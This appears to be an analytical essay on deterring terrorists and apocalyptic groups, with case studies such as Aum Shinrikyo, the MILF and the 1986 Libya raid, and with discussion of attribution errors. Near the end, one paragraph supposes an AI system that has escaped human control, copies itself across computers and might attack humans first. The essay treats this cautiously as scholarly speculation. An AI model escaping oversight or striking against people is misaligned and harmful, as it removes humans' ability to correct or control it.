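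Trager and Zagorcheva give Israel's response to the killing of its athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics as an example of narrow retaliation. Israel assassinated two of the three surviving attackers without significant harm to bystanders, though this took considerable human and material resources. But Kydd and Walter write that even a large military response that radicalises some moderates may make a country safer if it eliminates a group's leaders or discourages other groups.

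### Four destructive goals

"Wanting destruction" covers several different goals, and some of them leave the attacker with something to lose. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four:

- killing a large part of the human population
- destroying civilisation
- triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war
- causing human extinction

Torres treats these goals as largely separate from motives, so a religious sect and an environmental extremist might pursue the same one.

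All four raise a difficulty that ordinary terrorism does not. A fully successful attack may leave nobody able to retaliate, in which case only failed attempts are punished. In the state example, where L is 1,000 and half of all attempts fail, this lowers the left side of the condition from 800 to 395, still far more than the 40 needed. But if 95 percent of attempts succeed, the left side falls to about 30 while the right side rises to 85, and the threat no longer deters. Protected warheads solve this problem between nuclear states, but they are of little use against a small group if nobody is left who can identify or find it.

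**Mass killing.** People who want most of humanity to die may still expect to be among the survivors. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes RISE, a radical environmental group that planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. Members of such a group need to stay alive and free, so a threat of early arrest could influence them. The Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola, by contrast, said he would sacrifice himself without hesitating if pressing a button meant that millions of people would die. Threats of arrest or death would be unlikely to deter someone with that attitude.

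**The end of civilisation.** Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, wanted industrial society to collapse but did not want human beings to die out. Neo-Nazi "accelerationists" want to speed up a collapse because they think white supremacists would do well in the disorder that followed. Attackers like these hope to take part in the world after the collapse, and prison would prevent that, so the threat of punishment could deter them, at least until success seems close. Evidence that a damaged society would soon recover might also discourage them, because they want a lasting collapse.

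Some attackers want to trigger a war in which states do most of the damage. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a group that attacks a nuclear-armed state and plants evidence that a rival did it. This plan succeeds only if the victim retaliates quickly against the wrong country, so it is more promising against a state known for swift retaliation than against one known for checking first who was responsible. Plotters who want to survive the war also have a personal reason to fear discovery.

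**Extinction.** Torres (2016) points out in *Agential Risks* that someone who deliberately causes human extinction must want everyone else dead and be willing to die too. This rules out most states and political terrorists. Even an organisation that sends suicide bombers usually does so for the sake of people it expects to survive.

The philosophical position closest to this goal is strong negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters above everything else. Its critics have long objected that it seems to recommend painlessly ending all life. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had openly adopted it. In 2025, a man who held related beliefs bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, because he thought preventing births would prevent suffering. He died in the explosion, so no court could punish him.

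An attacker who wants to kill everyone may still hold back if he thinks a failed attack would be worse than none. In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), Torres argues that a negative utilitarian would prefer a weapon with a high probability of killing everybody to one that would leave more people suffering. If he values extinction at 100, a partial catastrophe at −200 and doing nothing at zero, attacking makes sense to him only when he thinks the chance of killing everyone is above two-thirds. Hospitals, vaccines and shelters could then deter him, because they make survivors more likely. This reason to hold back doesn't apply to a misanthrope who counts each death as a gain.

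### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the best-known organisation to have combined apocalyptic beliefs with weapons of mass destruction. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, immersed himself in apocalyptic literature and decided that Aum itself had to bring about the apocalypse. Kallenborn and Ackerman report that he expected to emerge from it as a new Christ. They also say, in an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, that he hoped to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

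Aum also had political ambitions. Kydd and Walter list its goals as seizing power in Japan and hastening the apocalypse. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Deterrence and Coercion of Non-State Actors* (2008), a study of ten conflicts between states and armed groups, says that Aum wanted to replace Japan's social and governmental structure with a visionary one. Asahara had plenty to lose, because he meant to survive the catastrophe and rule afterwards, and the police could easily reach his followers and buildings in Japan.

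Aum had money, laboratories and thousands of members, some with scientific training, but many of its projects failed. After its candidates lost in the 1990 parliamentary election, it tried to spread botulinum toxin, and in 1993 it released anthrax in Tokyo. Neither attack is known to have killed anyone, and the anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. Aum also looked for nuclear weapons and a machine that could cause earthquakes.

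Aum Shinrikyo had more success with sarin, a nerve agent, which it made at its compound near Mount Fuji. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen and injuring thousands.

In those years Aum had little reason to expect punishment. In 1989 members had murdered a lawyer who was working against the group, along with his wife and baby son, and the police did not solve the case until 1995. After the Matsumoto attack the police first suspected a local resident. A group that has killed repeatedly without being caught will probably think the chance of identification (*a*) is quite low. Aum's attacks are therefore weak evidence that an apocalyptic group ignores a likely punishment.

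The limited evidence suggests that Aum did respond to the police. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near the compound, and Aum destroyed most of its stock. In March the leaders learned that the police were about to search Aum's buildings. Japanese courts accepted that Asahara ordered the subway attack to disrupt those searches, which began two days after it. Members had made the sarin in a hurry, and its impurity probably kept the number of deaths down.

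Within three months, fear of the police led Aum first to give up most of a weapon and then, before the police arrived, to use what it could still make.

### The FBI's category of nihilistic violent extremism

Since the spring of 2025 the FBI has had an official label, "nihilistic violent extremists", for people who seem to want destruction. Its court filings define them as people who commit crimes in pursuit of political, social or religious goals that derive mainly from "a hatred of society at large". They must also want to make society collapse by spreading indiscriminate chaos, destruction and instability.

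One of the first people given the label was a 17-year-old from Wisconsin. Authorities accused him of murdering his parents to pay for a plot to assassinate President Trump, which he hoped would start a revolution and "save the white race".

The case counts come from researchers outside the FBI and measure different things. Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism*, an article defending the label, cites a preliminary review by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska Omaha. The review found more than two dozen federal arrests over several years that would fit the definition.

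In Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism, linked at least eight incidents of mass violence in the United States in 2024 to what it calls subcultures of nihilistic violence. It found that these incidents killed twice as many people as attacks by ideological extremists. The institute rejects the FBI's definition and counts attackers who have no overarching ideology, so its figures cannot be added to NCITE's.

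Supporters of the label say it is needed because investigators increasingly meet young attackers who mix scraps of several ideologies with personal grievances, and offices that use different names for these attackers find it harder to coordinate. They also quote the terrorism scholar Simon Purdue, who thinks nihilism makes an attacker more dangerous because it removes the instinct for self-preservation. If he is right, nihilists are especially hard to deter by threatening their lives.

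In *'Nihilistic Violent Extremism' Isn't a Thing*, Clifford (2026) wants to retire the label. He considers the term a contradiction because nihilists believe nothing has meaning or value, whereas the FBI's definition requires goals. He also thinks it groups people together mainly because they use the same online spaces.

He considers two of the groups it covers, No Lives Matter and Maniacs Murder Cult, to be neo-Nazi accelerationists who want collapse for the sake of what comes after it. The 764 network, which extorts minors into producing sexual material and harming themselves, seems to him to want status, sexual gratification and violent entertainment. He adds that news reports linked the May 2026 shooting at the Islamic Center of San Diego to nihilistic extremism, although the attackers' purported 75-page manifesto mentioned nihilism only once, as something to fight.

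The Institute for Strategic Dialogue agrees with Clifford that the definition is confused, but says that violence without an ideology is real. It cites a 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed several girls at his school and wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". The FBI seems to have noticed a real change but defined it badly. A common vocabulary may help investigators share files, as the label's supporters say, but the label does not show what a particular suspect wants.

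Whether a threat deters a suspect depends on what the suspect wants. An accelerationist who hopes to live in a white homeland can lose that future by going to prison. Someone who attacks to become famous may welcome a dramatic trial. Clifford has seen people tied to 764 boasting that the authorities now rank them with the Islamic State and al-Qaeda. For them the official label is a reward, and a quiet prosecution would probably deter better than a well-publicised one. Few of the people under the label appear to want collapse for its own sake, so the arrest figures are a poor measure of how many adversaries value destruction.

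### Three routes to existential harm

Kallenborn and Ackerman ask whether terrorists could cause existential harm, by which they mean human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. They describe three routes to it.

An existential attack would either cause the harm directly or set off other events that caused it. They think engineered microorganisms are the only existing weapons that could plausibly let a small group cause such harm directly, because a disease can spread by itself. But they point to persistent technical obstacles and to society's ability to respond. The main indirect method would be to start a nuclear war, either by breaking into the systems that control the weapons or feeding them false information, or by manipulating political leaders. Either approach would need great skill, and manipulating leaders would also depend on their reacting as the attackers predicted.

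An existential spoiler would sabotage other people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe. If a large asteroid were about to hit the earth, for instance, bombing the launch site might be enough to stop a mission to deflect it. The attack might take few resources, but it would cause existential harm only if a disaster were imminent and nobody could repeat the mission in time. The saboteur might not want anyone to die. An environmentalist might wreck a project to cool the climate because he thought the project would harm nature.

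Systemic harm is an unintended result of ordinary terrorism. A large attack might lead governments to neglect other dangers, or to ban research that would have helped against a later natural pandemic. In another of Kallenborn and Ackerman's examples, a state rushes to deploy a highly capable AI system against terrorists and removes its safeguards to save time. In these scenarios much of the damage comes from the response, so a government that retaliates without restraint can add to the danger.

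Threats of punishment are more likely to deter some of these attackers than others. Someone who plans to exterminate humanity may be impossible to deter, but an environmentalist saboteur may value his life and freedom as much as any other criminal does. A threat to punish systemic harm cannot deter terrorists who would cause it by accident, because they never considered it, but an ordinary threat of punishment for terrorism may still prevent the attack.

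Kallenborn and Ackerman judge existential harm from terrorism to be extremely unlikely, at least in the near to medium term. They base this on the capabilities an attack would need and the coincidences it would depend on, and they call their comparison of the routes to such harm preliminary. There can be no direct evidence, because no one would survive a successful attack to study it. They also warn that technical advances, including in AI, could lower the barriers considerably. Their estimate covers only existential harm, so it does not show that an attack killing a million people is unlikely.

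### Are there enough such attackers to matter?

A sceptic could reply that people who want only destruction hardly exist, and that the few who do are too isolated or disturbed to achieve much. The record of organised terrorism mostly supports this view. Kydd and Walter examined the 42 groups on the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations in 2005 and found that 31 sought regime change and 19 sought territorial change, with some seeking both. They ascribed an apocalyptic goal only to Aum, which they also counted among the groups seeking regime change. But the list covers only foreign groups that the American government chose to designate, so it cannot show how rare the motive is among individuals.

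Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity, out of despair, delusion or peculiar beliefs. But they also think one person would find it much harder to cause existential harm than a group would. A group usually needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies call for everyone's death, so many people with the most extreme goals would fail to recruit others.

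This screen can fail. A leader can hide his purpose from the people who work for him, so a technician might help with an apocalyptic plan while believing he is helping to start a revolution. Aum also shows that a group can attract educated people to a plan that outsiders find absurd. Aum's failures support the sceptic's view that such groups tend to be incompetent, but it still made a nerve agent and used it twice.

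The sceptic's argument is strongest while the means of mass killing are scarce. Suppose one person in 100 million wants to kill everyone, which would be 80 people in the world. If only 8,000 people have the necessary skills, and skill is unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both is 0.00008. The same 80 people would be much more dangerous if the skills became common, and threats probably could not deter most of them.

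### Waiting for a larger attack

The threat of retaliation may sometimes delay an attacker who cannot be persuaded to give up. Trager and Zagorcheva call this temporary deterrence. If a small attack would lead the state to destroy the group, the group may hold back until it is strong enough for a larger one. It waits to keep its chance of doing more damage, not because it fears punishment as such.

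Suppose a group could carry out a small attack now, worth 20 to it. It is also preparing a large attack worth 100, with an even chance of success, so the large attack has an expected value of 50. Without a threat of retaliation, the group would attempt both, for a total of 70. But if the small attack brought an 81 percent chance of retaliation that ended the larger plan, striking now would be worth 20 plus 19 percent of 50, or 29.5. Skipping the small attack would be worth 50, so the group would wait.

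From outside, this lull looks like successful deterrence. Trager and Zagorcheva warn that a state may become complacent during it and then suffer a much worse attack. They suggest that this pattern might explain why terrorist attacks in the 1990s became less frequent but deadlier, although other explanations are possible. The National Institute for Public Policy counted a group as deterred, at least for a time, if it could still attack but refrained. By that standard, a group quietly preparing a worse attack would also count as deterred. The institute warns that deterrence of such groups may be fragile and temporary.

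A lull still helps if the state uses it to find the group. Trager and Zagorcheva think terrorists are unlikely to wait very long, because years of preparation may be discovered. In the example, suppose the group learns that the police have a 60 percent chance of stopping its larger plan while it waits. Waiting is then worth only 20, compared with 23.8 for striking at once, so the group attacks early with whatever it has, much as Aum did in March 1995. Investigators who find such a group therefore need to seize its weapons and leaders before it knows they are coming.

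## Groups without territory and what can be threatened instead

Like other stateless groups, Aum Shinrikyo had no capital, army or population to protect, the things nuclear strategists planned to destroy. But the police could still search its compound near Mount Fuji and arrest its leaders.

A group without territory still needs people, money, somewhere to train and some prospect of getting what it wants. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that many groups have known base areas, as al-Qaeda did in Afghanistan until 2001. Others live scattered among ordinary people, as the Shining Path did in Peru. Scattered groups are harder to find but tend to be smaller.

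A state can set back a group's cause without finding its members. It can send money and weapons to the government the group is fighting, press that government to refuse concessions, help the group's rivals, or restrict the group's travel and fundraising. These measures restore some of L, the loss from retaliation, even though the group has no cities to attack.

Trager and Zagorcheva think threats of force are most useful when force would work only moderately well. If a state could easily destroy a group, it would have little reason to bargain, and if it could not hurt the group, it would have nothing to threaten it with. Between these extremes, both sides may prefer an arrangement in which neither inflicts as much harm as it could.

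### The parts of a terrorist system

Davis and Jenkins treat al-Qaeda as a system of people with different jobs and amounts to lose. A threat that does not deter its leader may still deter the businessman who pays for the explosives. The table below follows their analysis except for the row on lieutenants, whose losses they do not list. That row is inferred from the earlier evidence about commanders who send others to die.

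| Part of the system | What it can lose | Pressure that might work |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Power, the cause, family and comrades | Turning leaders against each other, making operations riskier, persuading them that attacks harm the cause |
| Lieutenants | Rank, freedom, life | Arrest, or a safe way out for those who stop |
| Financiers | Wealth, social position, life | Confiscation, prison, public disgrace |
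| Logisticians | Freedom, life, reputation | Prison, public disgrace |
| Foot soldiers | The cause, excitement, family | Riskier missions, visible defeats |
| Supporting population | Survival, hope of a better life | Aid and a peace process, along with reminders of who is stronger |
| Preachers and ideologues | Status, power, their family's welfare | Discrediting them, monitoring them, cutting off their funds, prison |

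Several of these pressures are not threats of retaliation, so Davis and Jenkins prefer the term "influence". Financiers are the best candidates for ordinary punishment. Some of bin Laden's backers had wealth, family and prestige to lose, and a government could find and seize their assets. Investigators cannot trace every donor in advance, but after a large attack they can concentrate on tracing the money behind it.

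Pursuing a financier or organiser abroad may harm a government's other interests more than the one case seems to justify. In 1985 Palestinian gunmen hijacked the cruise ship Achille Lauro. Italy released the leader of the group responsible, and Trager and Zagorcheva say that Washington was unwilling to accept the diplomatic damage of making the Italians keep him. They argue that a government interested in deterrence should sometimes accept such damage, because the punishment also affects what future organisers expect.

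Listing things to threaten is much easier than getting anyone to carry out the threats. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and other governments in the region would have to carry out many of the measures that Davis and Jenkins propose, and they had their own political reasons to hesitate. If financiers know that their own government will protect them, r is low for them however angry Washington is.

### Motivation and shared preferences

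Trager and Zagorcheva sort groups by how much they value their political goals compared with life, liberty and property, and by whether the state making the threat could tolerate some of those goals. This gives four kinds of group, although both distinctions are matters of degree.

| | The state can accept some of the group's goals | The group and the state want exactly opposite things |
|---|---|---|
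| **Weaker motivation** | Threaten life, liberty or property | Threaten life, liberty or property |
| **Stronger motivation** | Threaten the political goals | Expect a delay at most |

They recommend deterrence by denial against all four kinds. Protecting targets better reduces what terrorism can achieve, which weakens the motive for it. The delay in the last cell is the temporary deterrence described earlier.

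The framework's most original part is about highly motivated groups whose goals a state can partly accept. Such a group may ignore threats to its members' lives, but the more it cares about its cause, the more it has to fear from threats to that cause.

Suppose a rebel group values self-government at 500 and thinks it has a 40 percent chance of getting it. Helping a foreign terrorist network would be worth 30 to the group. A powerful state threatens to enter the local war if the group helps, and its entry would cut the chance of self-government to 20 percent. The threatened loss is 20 percent of 500, or 100. If the group thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the state will find out and respond, the expected loss is 50, which is more than 30, so the group refuses.

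If the group values self-government at 1,000 instead, the expected loss rises to 100. But at the original value, a group with only a 2 percent chance of self-government to begin with could lose at most 10, or 5 after allowing for the chance of discovery. The state has almost nothing to threaten when a group has so little chance of success, so it may need to give the group some prospect of success that it can then threaten to take away.

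This works only with concessions that the state can withdraw. A promise to stay out of a local war qualifies, because the state can always intervene later. Releasing prisoners usually does not, because the state cannot easily recapture them and a highly motivated group does not fear capture. Any visible concession may also encourage other groups to demand the same.

Leaving a group with no hope can make matters worse. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that Egypt's success against Islamic Jihad may have led militants such as Ayman al-Zawahiri to look for new targets and join bin Laden. A state may also do better to limit a group's violence than to demand that it stop. Under a 1996 agreement, for instance, Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel but kept fighting Israeli forces in southern Lebanon. The agreement mostly held until the 2006 war.

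Analysts cannot easily tell in advance where a group belongs in the framework. If they call a group highly motivated only after a threat has failed, the framework fits any result and so cannot predict which threats will work. Davis and Jenkins draw a useful distinction between terrorists with practical goals, who stop when they no longer need violence, and those driven by action or religious commitment, who change their objectives in order to continue. A group that keeps adding demands when a government meets the old ones is probably one that no concession will satisfy.

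Governments also have to deter many groups at once, with too few agents and soldiers to pursue them all. Trager and Zagorcheva propose that a state threaten to concentrate on whichever group proves most dangerous. Each group would then try to be a little less violent than the others, without knowing what the others planned. The scheme assumes that no group wants to be singled out as the most dangerous, but a group that competes for recruits might.

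### Acting early in a plot

Trager and Zagorcheva recommend punishing people for early steps towards an attack. They also advise states to aim threats of punishment at the less committed or more visible people in a network.

Suppose a financier values a successful attack at 20, thinks it has a 10 percent chance of success, and would lose 100 if the police traced his donation. The attack's expected value to him is only 2, so if he gains nothing by refusing to fund it, a 2 percent chance of punishment is enough to deter him, provided that innocent donors aren't punished too.

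Early steps often look innocent, however, as the September 11 plotters' flying lessons did. Suppose the police punish 6 percent of people who finance attacks, but also 5 percent of people who give to harmless charities. Financing an attack then adds only one percentage point to a financier's risk of punishment, which in this example is too little to deter him. If the police cut their mistakes to 1 percent, it adds five points, which is enough. Early punishment therefore needs better evidence than its supporters sometimes suggest.

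### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front

Trager and Zagorcheva test their argument on the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting for greater autonomy for the Moros, the Muslims of the southern Philippines. In 2000 the Philippine army captured the group's main base, Camp Abubakar, but the group kept fighting. Trager and Zagorcheva take this as evidence that it was strongly motivated.

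The MILF had also helped more dangerous organisations. According to Western and Asian intelligence sources, it opened Camp Abubakar to foreign jihadists at bin Laden's request and set up three more camps for foreigners in the 1990s. Members of Jemaah Islamiah, the Southeast Asian network behind the 2002 Bali bombing, trained with the MILF. But the MILF did not share these organisations' worldwide aims, and it condemned the September 11 attacks.

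After September 2001, the American and Philippine governments tried to separate the MILF from its foreign partners. Their main threat was to put the MILF on the American list of foreign terrorist organisations, which would have made it harder for the group to raise money abroad. In 2003 the American ambassador publicly linked this threat to violence against civilians. He also warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in American aid unless the group cut its ties with Jemaah Islamiah. In return, the MILF could expect Manila to keep negotiating about autonomy and the United States to stay out of the war.

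The MILF's behaviour changed. In May 2002 it agreed to set up the Ad Hoc Joint Action Group with the government to act against kidnappers and other criminals in MILF territory. That November it promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence about a kidnapping gang that had broken away from it, including information on former MILF members.

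When an adversary does nothing, it can be hard to tell whether threats deterred it or it never wanted to act. This case avoids that problem because the MILF had worked with these networks before, so it plainly saw some benefit in doing so. But the ambassador's public warnings cannot explain the agreement of May 2002 or the promise of that November, because they came after both. Earlier threats, spoken or implied, might explain them. American troops had been helping the Philippine army fight Abu Sayyaf, a smaller kidnapping group nearby, since January 2002.

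About 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers took part in the campaign against Abu Sayyaf, and they killed several hundred of its members. But most of its leaders survived, two of the three hostages died, and the group moved from the island of Basilan to Jolo. Trager and Zagorcheva conclude that bargaining worked better with the MILF than force did with Abu Sayyaf. That comparison is weak because Abu Sayyaf seemed interested mainly in ransom money and had less to gain from a political settlement.

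The MILF may have had other reasons to change course. Peace talks had begun before September 11, and Trager and Zagorcheva admit that they can only speculate about whether threats helped the talks. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Summary Report of Deterrence and Non State Actors* (2021) warns that factors unrelated to the immediate conflict can influence a group's leaders. The break with Jemaah Islamiah was also incomplete at first, since a Philippine news report in October 2003 claimed that the two groups were still working together.

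Later events support the bargaining argument but also show how long a bargain can take. In 2008 the Philippine Supreme Court blocked a draft deal on Moro land, fighting resumed, and a faction that rejected compromise later broke away from the MILF. The government and the MILF signed a full peace agreement in 2014. In January 2015 police commandos went into Mamasapano, in an area where both the MILF and the breakaway faction had fighters, to find a Malaysian bomb-maker linked to Jemaah Islamiah. They killed him, but 44 of the police died in the fighting that followed. The MILF had promised more than 12 years earlier to help arrest such people, but it had been unable or unwilling to keep him out of the area.

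The Philippines created the autonomous Bangsamoro region in 2019, and the MILF's leader, Murad Ebrahim, became its interim chief minister. *3rd-party monitoring team seeks commitment to Bangsamoro deal ahead of polls* (Gökce, 2026) reports that the region's first election, due in 2022, was repeatedly postponed. In March 2025 Manila replaced Murad, and the independent monitors of the peace agreement objected that Manila had changed the agreed terms unilaterally.

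Bangsamoro finally elected its own parliament on 14 September 2026. In a statement, the monitors praised the turnout but said they were deeply concerned about killings before and during the vote (SunStar, *First parliamentary elections in Bangsamoro are big achievement*, 2026). The MILF's chief negotiator alleged that five people had died and complained of vote-buying (Yeni Şafak, *Philippines, Moro Islamic Liberation Front reaffirm KL peace commitments after Bangsamoro elections*, 2026).

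Many MILF fighters still have their weapons. By July 2024, 26,145 of the 40,000 combatants covered by the agreement had demobilised, according to *Completion of MILF decommissioning pushed to advance Bangsamoro peace, says SAP Lagdameo* (2026). In 2025 the MILF put off the last phase, which involved about 14,000 people, because it doubted the government would deliver the promised economic help. Talks resumed in August 2026, and that September the two sides extended the joint action group, which they had agreed to create in 2002, for another year.

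The MILF has held back its last fighters from disarmament, and Manila can likewise delay aid, so each side has a way to punish the other for breaking their agreement. This may be why the agreement has lasted, although it also gives each side a reason not to carry it out fully.

### Sponsors, hosts and careless suppliers

Some groups without territory depend on a government that does have a capital and an army. Threatening that government puts a return address back into the problem, but what the threat can achieve depends on how the government is involved:

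- A **sponsor** gives a group money, weapons, training or orders because it wants the group to act.
- A **host** lets a group live and organise on its territory, whether from sympathy, fear or inability to remove it.
- A **negligent supplier** wants no attack, but fails to guard weapons, materials or knowledge that attackers then obtain.

Sponsors fit deterrence theory best because they can comply with a threat by stopping their support. Trager and Zagorcheva expect a powerful state's response to grow with the size of the attack, so a sponsor might get away with helping a group plant small bombs but would have to be far more careful about helping it kill thousands. The victim has to trace the group to its sponsor before it can respond, so a sponsor that expects to stay hidden has less to fear.

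Threatening a host is usually compellence, because the host must change what it is doing. In 1998 Turkey massed troops on its border with Syria and demanded that Syria stop sheltering the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was fighting the Turkish state. Syria expelled the PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, and Turkish agents captured him in Kenya a few months later. The Syrian government was strong enough to expel him and did not depend on the PKK for its survival. In 2001, by contrast, the Taliban refused to hand over bin Laden and lost control of Afghanistan.

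Retaliation makes least sense against a negligent supplier. If thieves steal a pathogen, the government responsible for the laboratory may be as alarmed as anyone, and a threat to bomb its capital would be hard to believe, especially if that government had nuclear weapons. The threat could also do harm, because a government that expects punishment for losing dangerous material has a reason to hide the loss, even though other countries need to hear about it quickly.

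Davis and Jenkins would apply these distinctions less strictly for the most dangerous weapons. They propose that the United States announce it will hold responsible any state that even tolerates terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The United States would accept weaker evidence of guilt, attack first across borders, and remove governments by force. Davis and Jenkins hope this will frighten rulers into acting against terrorists on their own soil.

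Retaliating on weaker evidence makes punishment more likely for guilty governments, but also for innocent ones. Suppose a government currently sees a 50 percent chance of punishment if it helps terrorists and a 5 percent chance if it does not. If a lower standard of evidence raises these to 80 and 40 percent, the gap falls from 45 to 40 percentage points, and the government has slightly less reason to refuse help. A threat to punish governments that merely tolerate terrorists works only if a government that makes a real effort to stop them can expect to be spared.

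### The 1986 raid on Libya

On 5 April 1986 a bomb exploded in a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers, killing three people. The United States blamed Libya and ten days later bombed targets in Tripoli and Benghazi, partly with aircraft based in Britain. President Reagan hoped the raid would make Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, stop sponsoring terrorism. In 2001 a Berlin court found that Libyan agents had helped plan the discotheque bombing but did not establish that Gaddafi had ordered it.

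The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler examined the raid's effects in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993). They used quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988, divided into types such as hijackings, bombings and assassinations. With a statistical model, they estimated how the number of attacks of each type normally depended on earlier attacks, then tested whether that pattern changed when a government adopted a new policy. Studying several types together let them see whether terrorists who gave up one method turned to another.

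Researchers found no lasting reduction in attacks on American interests after the 1986 US raid on Libya. Attacks on American and British targets rose soon afterwards, then fell below their usual level for a while before recovering. Within days of the raid, captors in Lebanon had killed one American and two British hostages. The lull probably occurred because groups had brought forward attacks they were already planning. If a network that usually carries out ten attacks a quarter carries out 16 in one quarter and four in the next, retaliation appears to have worked in the second quarter, but the total for the two quarters is still 20.

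This is better evidence than a simple comparison of the months before and after the raid. But it covers only one raid, at a time when the United States was also strengthening its embassies and European governments were expelling Libyan diplomats. The counts also include attacks by groups that had nothing to do with Libya, so a change in what Gaddafi was willing to sponsor might not show up in them.

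Incident counts also give equal weight to small and large attacks. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, and the attack appeared in the data as a single incident. A court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer, and in 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials. Many people have suspected that Lockerbie was revenge for the 1986 raid, but nobody has proved it. Either way, Libya's involvement makes it hard to argue that the raid had ended its support for terrorism.

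### India and Pakistan in 2025

India has tried to deter attacks by groups based in Pakistan by striking inside territory Pakistan controls. It did so in 2016 and 2019, after attacks on its security forces in Kashmir, a region both countries claim. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, a resort in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based militant group, and accused Pakistan of supporting the attackers. Pakistan denied involvement and offered to cooperate with a neutral investigation.

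On 7 May India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. It called the sites terrorist infrastructure, said it had avoided military targets, and later claimed to have killed more than 100 militants. Pakistan said the strikes had hit mosques and homes and killed 31 civilians. Jaish-e-Mohammed, another militant group, announced that ten relatives of its leader had died in the strike on Bahawalpur. The announcement supports India's claim that the site was linked to the group, but it does not show that the people killed there were fighters.

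The two countries then attacked each other's military bases with missiles and drones until a ceasefire on 10 May. Each claimed victory. Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian fighter aircraft, and India's most senior military officer later admitted that India had lost some, without saying how many.

Two days after the ceasefire, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that India would respond to future attacks on its own terms, would not give in to "nuclear blackmail", and would not distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. Indian officials had already said that India would treat any future act of terrorism as an act of war.

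Such a policy is meant to raise r, the chance of retaliation, by committing India in advance. It also makes it harder for India to ignore an attack that Pakistan did not order. Anyone who wants the two countries to fight, including a militant who has fallen out with the Pakistani army, now has a better chance of starting a war with one shooting.

A possible test of the policy came on 10 November 2025, when a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than ten people. India called it a terrorist attack, and police connected the suspects with Jaish-e-Mohammed, but India did not strike Pakistan in the weeks that followed. India may have lacked evidence that anyone in Pakistan had directed the attack, in which case holding back was sensible. But Pakistan may also have concluded that India's threat has more conditions than its wording suggests.

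These events do not show whether the strikes of May 2025 deterred anyone. Attacks that provoke an Indian response are years apart, so we would expect several quiet months even if nothing had changed. The longer record is discouraging, because India retaliated in 2016 and with greater force in 2019, and the Pahalgam attack still followed. Still, India's strikes may have prevented other attacks that nobody outside the groups knows about.

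### People whom these threats do not reach

Trager and Zagorcheva note that deterring particular people weakens a group only when it has trouble replacing them. If 50 volunteers compete for five places on a suicide mission and a threat frightens away 40 of them, the group still has twice as many as it needs. If a group planning a nerve agent attack has only one chemist who can make the agent, deterring that chemist may end the plan. Threats are therefore most useful against people with rare skills or a great deal of money, and least useful against foot soldiers.

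A sponsor can also lose control of the group it helped build. A group that raises its own money and chooses its own targets may ignore an order to stop, and may even attack to embarrass a sponsor that has started to negotiate. Bombing the sponsor then punishes a government for something it could not prevent, and may weaken the police and army that would have to suppress the group. A threat to cut off supplies affects the group's plans only while the group still depends on those supplies.

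Lone attackers are even harder to deter, because they have no financier, commander or sponsor to threaten. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, built his own bombs in a cabin in Montana and sent or planted them for 17 years. His brother recognised his ideas when newspapers published his manifesto in 1995, and helped the FBI find him. Families and acquaintances can help the police identify a lone attacker only if they notice something and are willing to report it, and threatening to punish them along with the attacker would give them a reason to keep quiet.

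Some recent papers extend the problem to an AI system that has escaped human control. Such a system would have no population or territory, and if it could copy itself to many computers, destroying one of them might do it little harm. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans and a powerful AI with conflicting goals would each have reason to disable the other first. They propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, which would give the systems something to gain from peace and to lose by attacking. This argument is much more speculative than anything else in this section because it assumes an AI with stable goals of its own that can survive without its developers' computers, and because it rests on game theory, with no record of past conflicts to test it against. An AI that still needed particular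 data centres, electricity and human help would have plenty to lose.

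## Identifying who was responsible

A financier or sponsor fears punishment only if investigators are likely to connect him with the attack. Writers on cyberattacks often treat the expected punishment as proportional to the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, which is a in the condition for deterrence. Halving a then halves the expected punishment. But victims sometimes blame the wrong people or react to attacks that never happened, and those mistakes affect the condition differently.

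### Three kinds of mistake

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, distinguish three errors and illustrate them with cases from computer security.

| Error | Effect on the condition | Case |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarm:** the victim perceives an attack that never took place | Raises f, the chance of punishment without having attacked | In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. The intruders were testers hired by the party's Michigan branch. |
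| **Missed attack:** the victim does not notice an attack | Lowers a | The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while Iran blamed bad parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage. |
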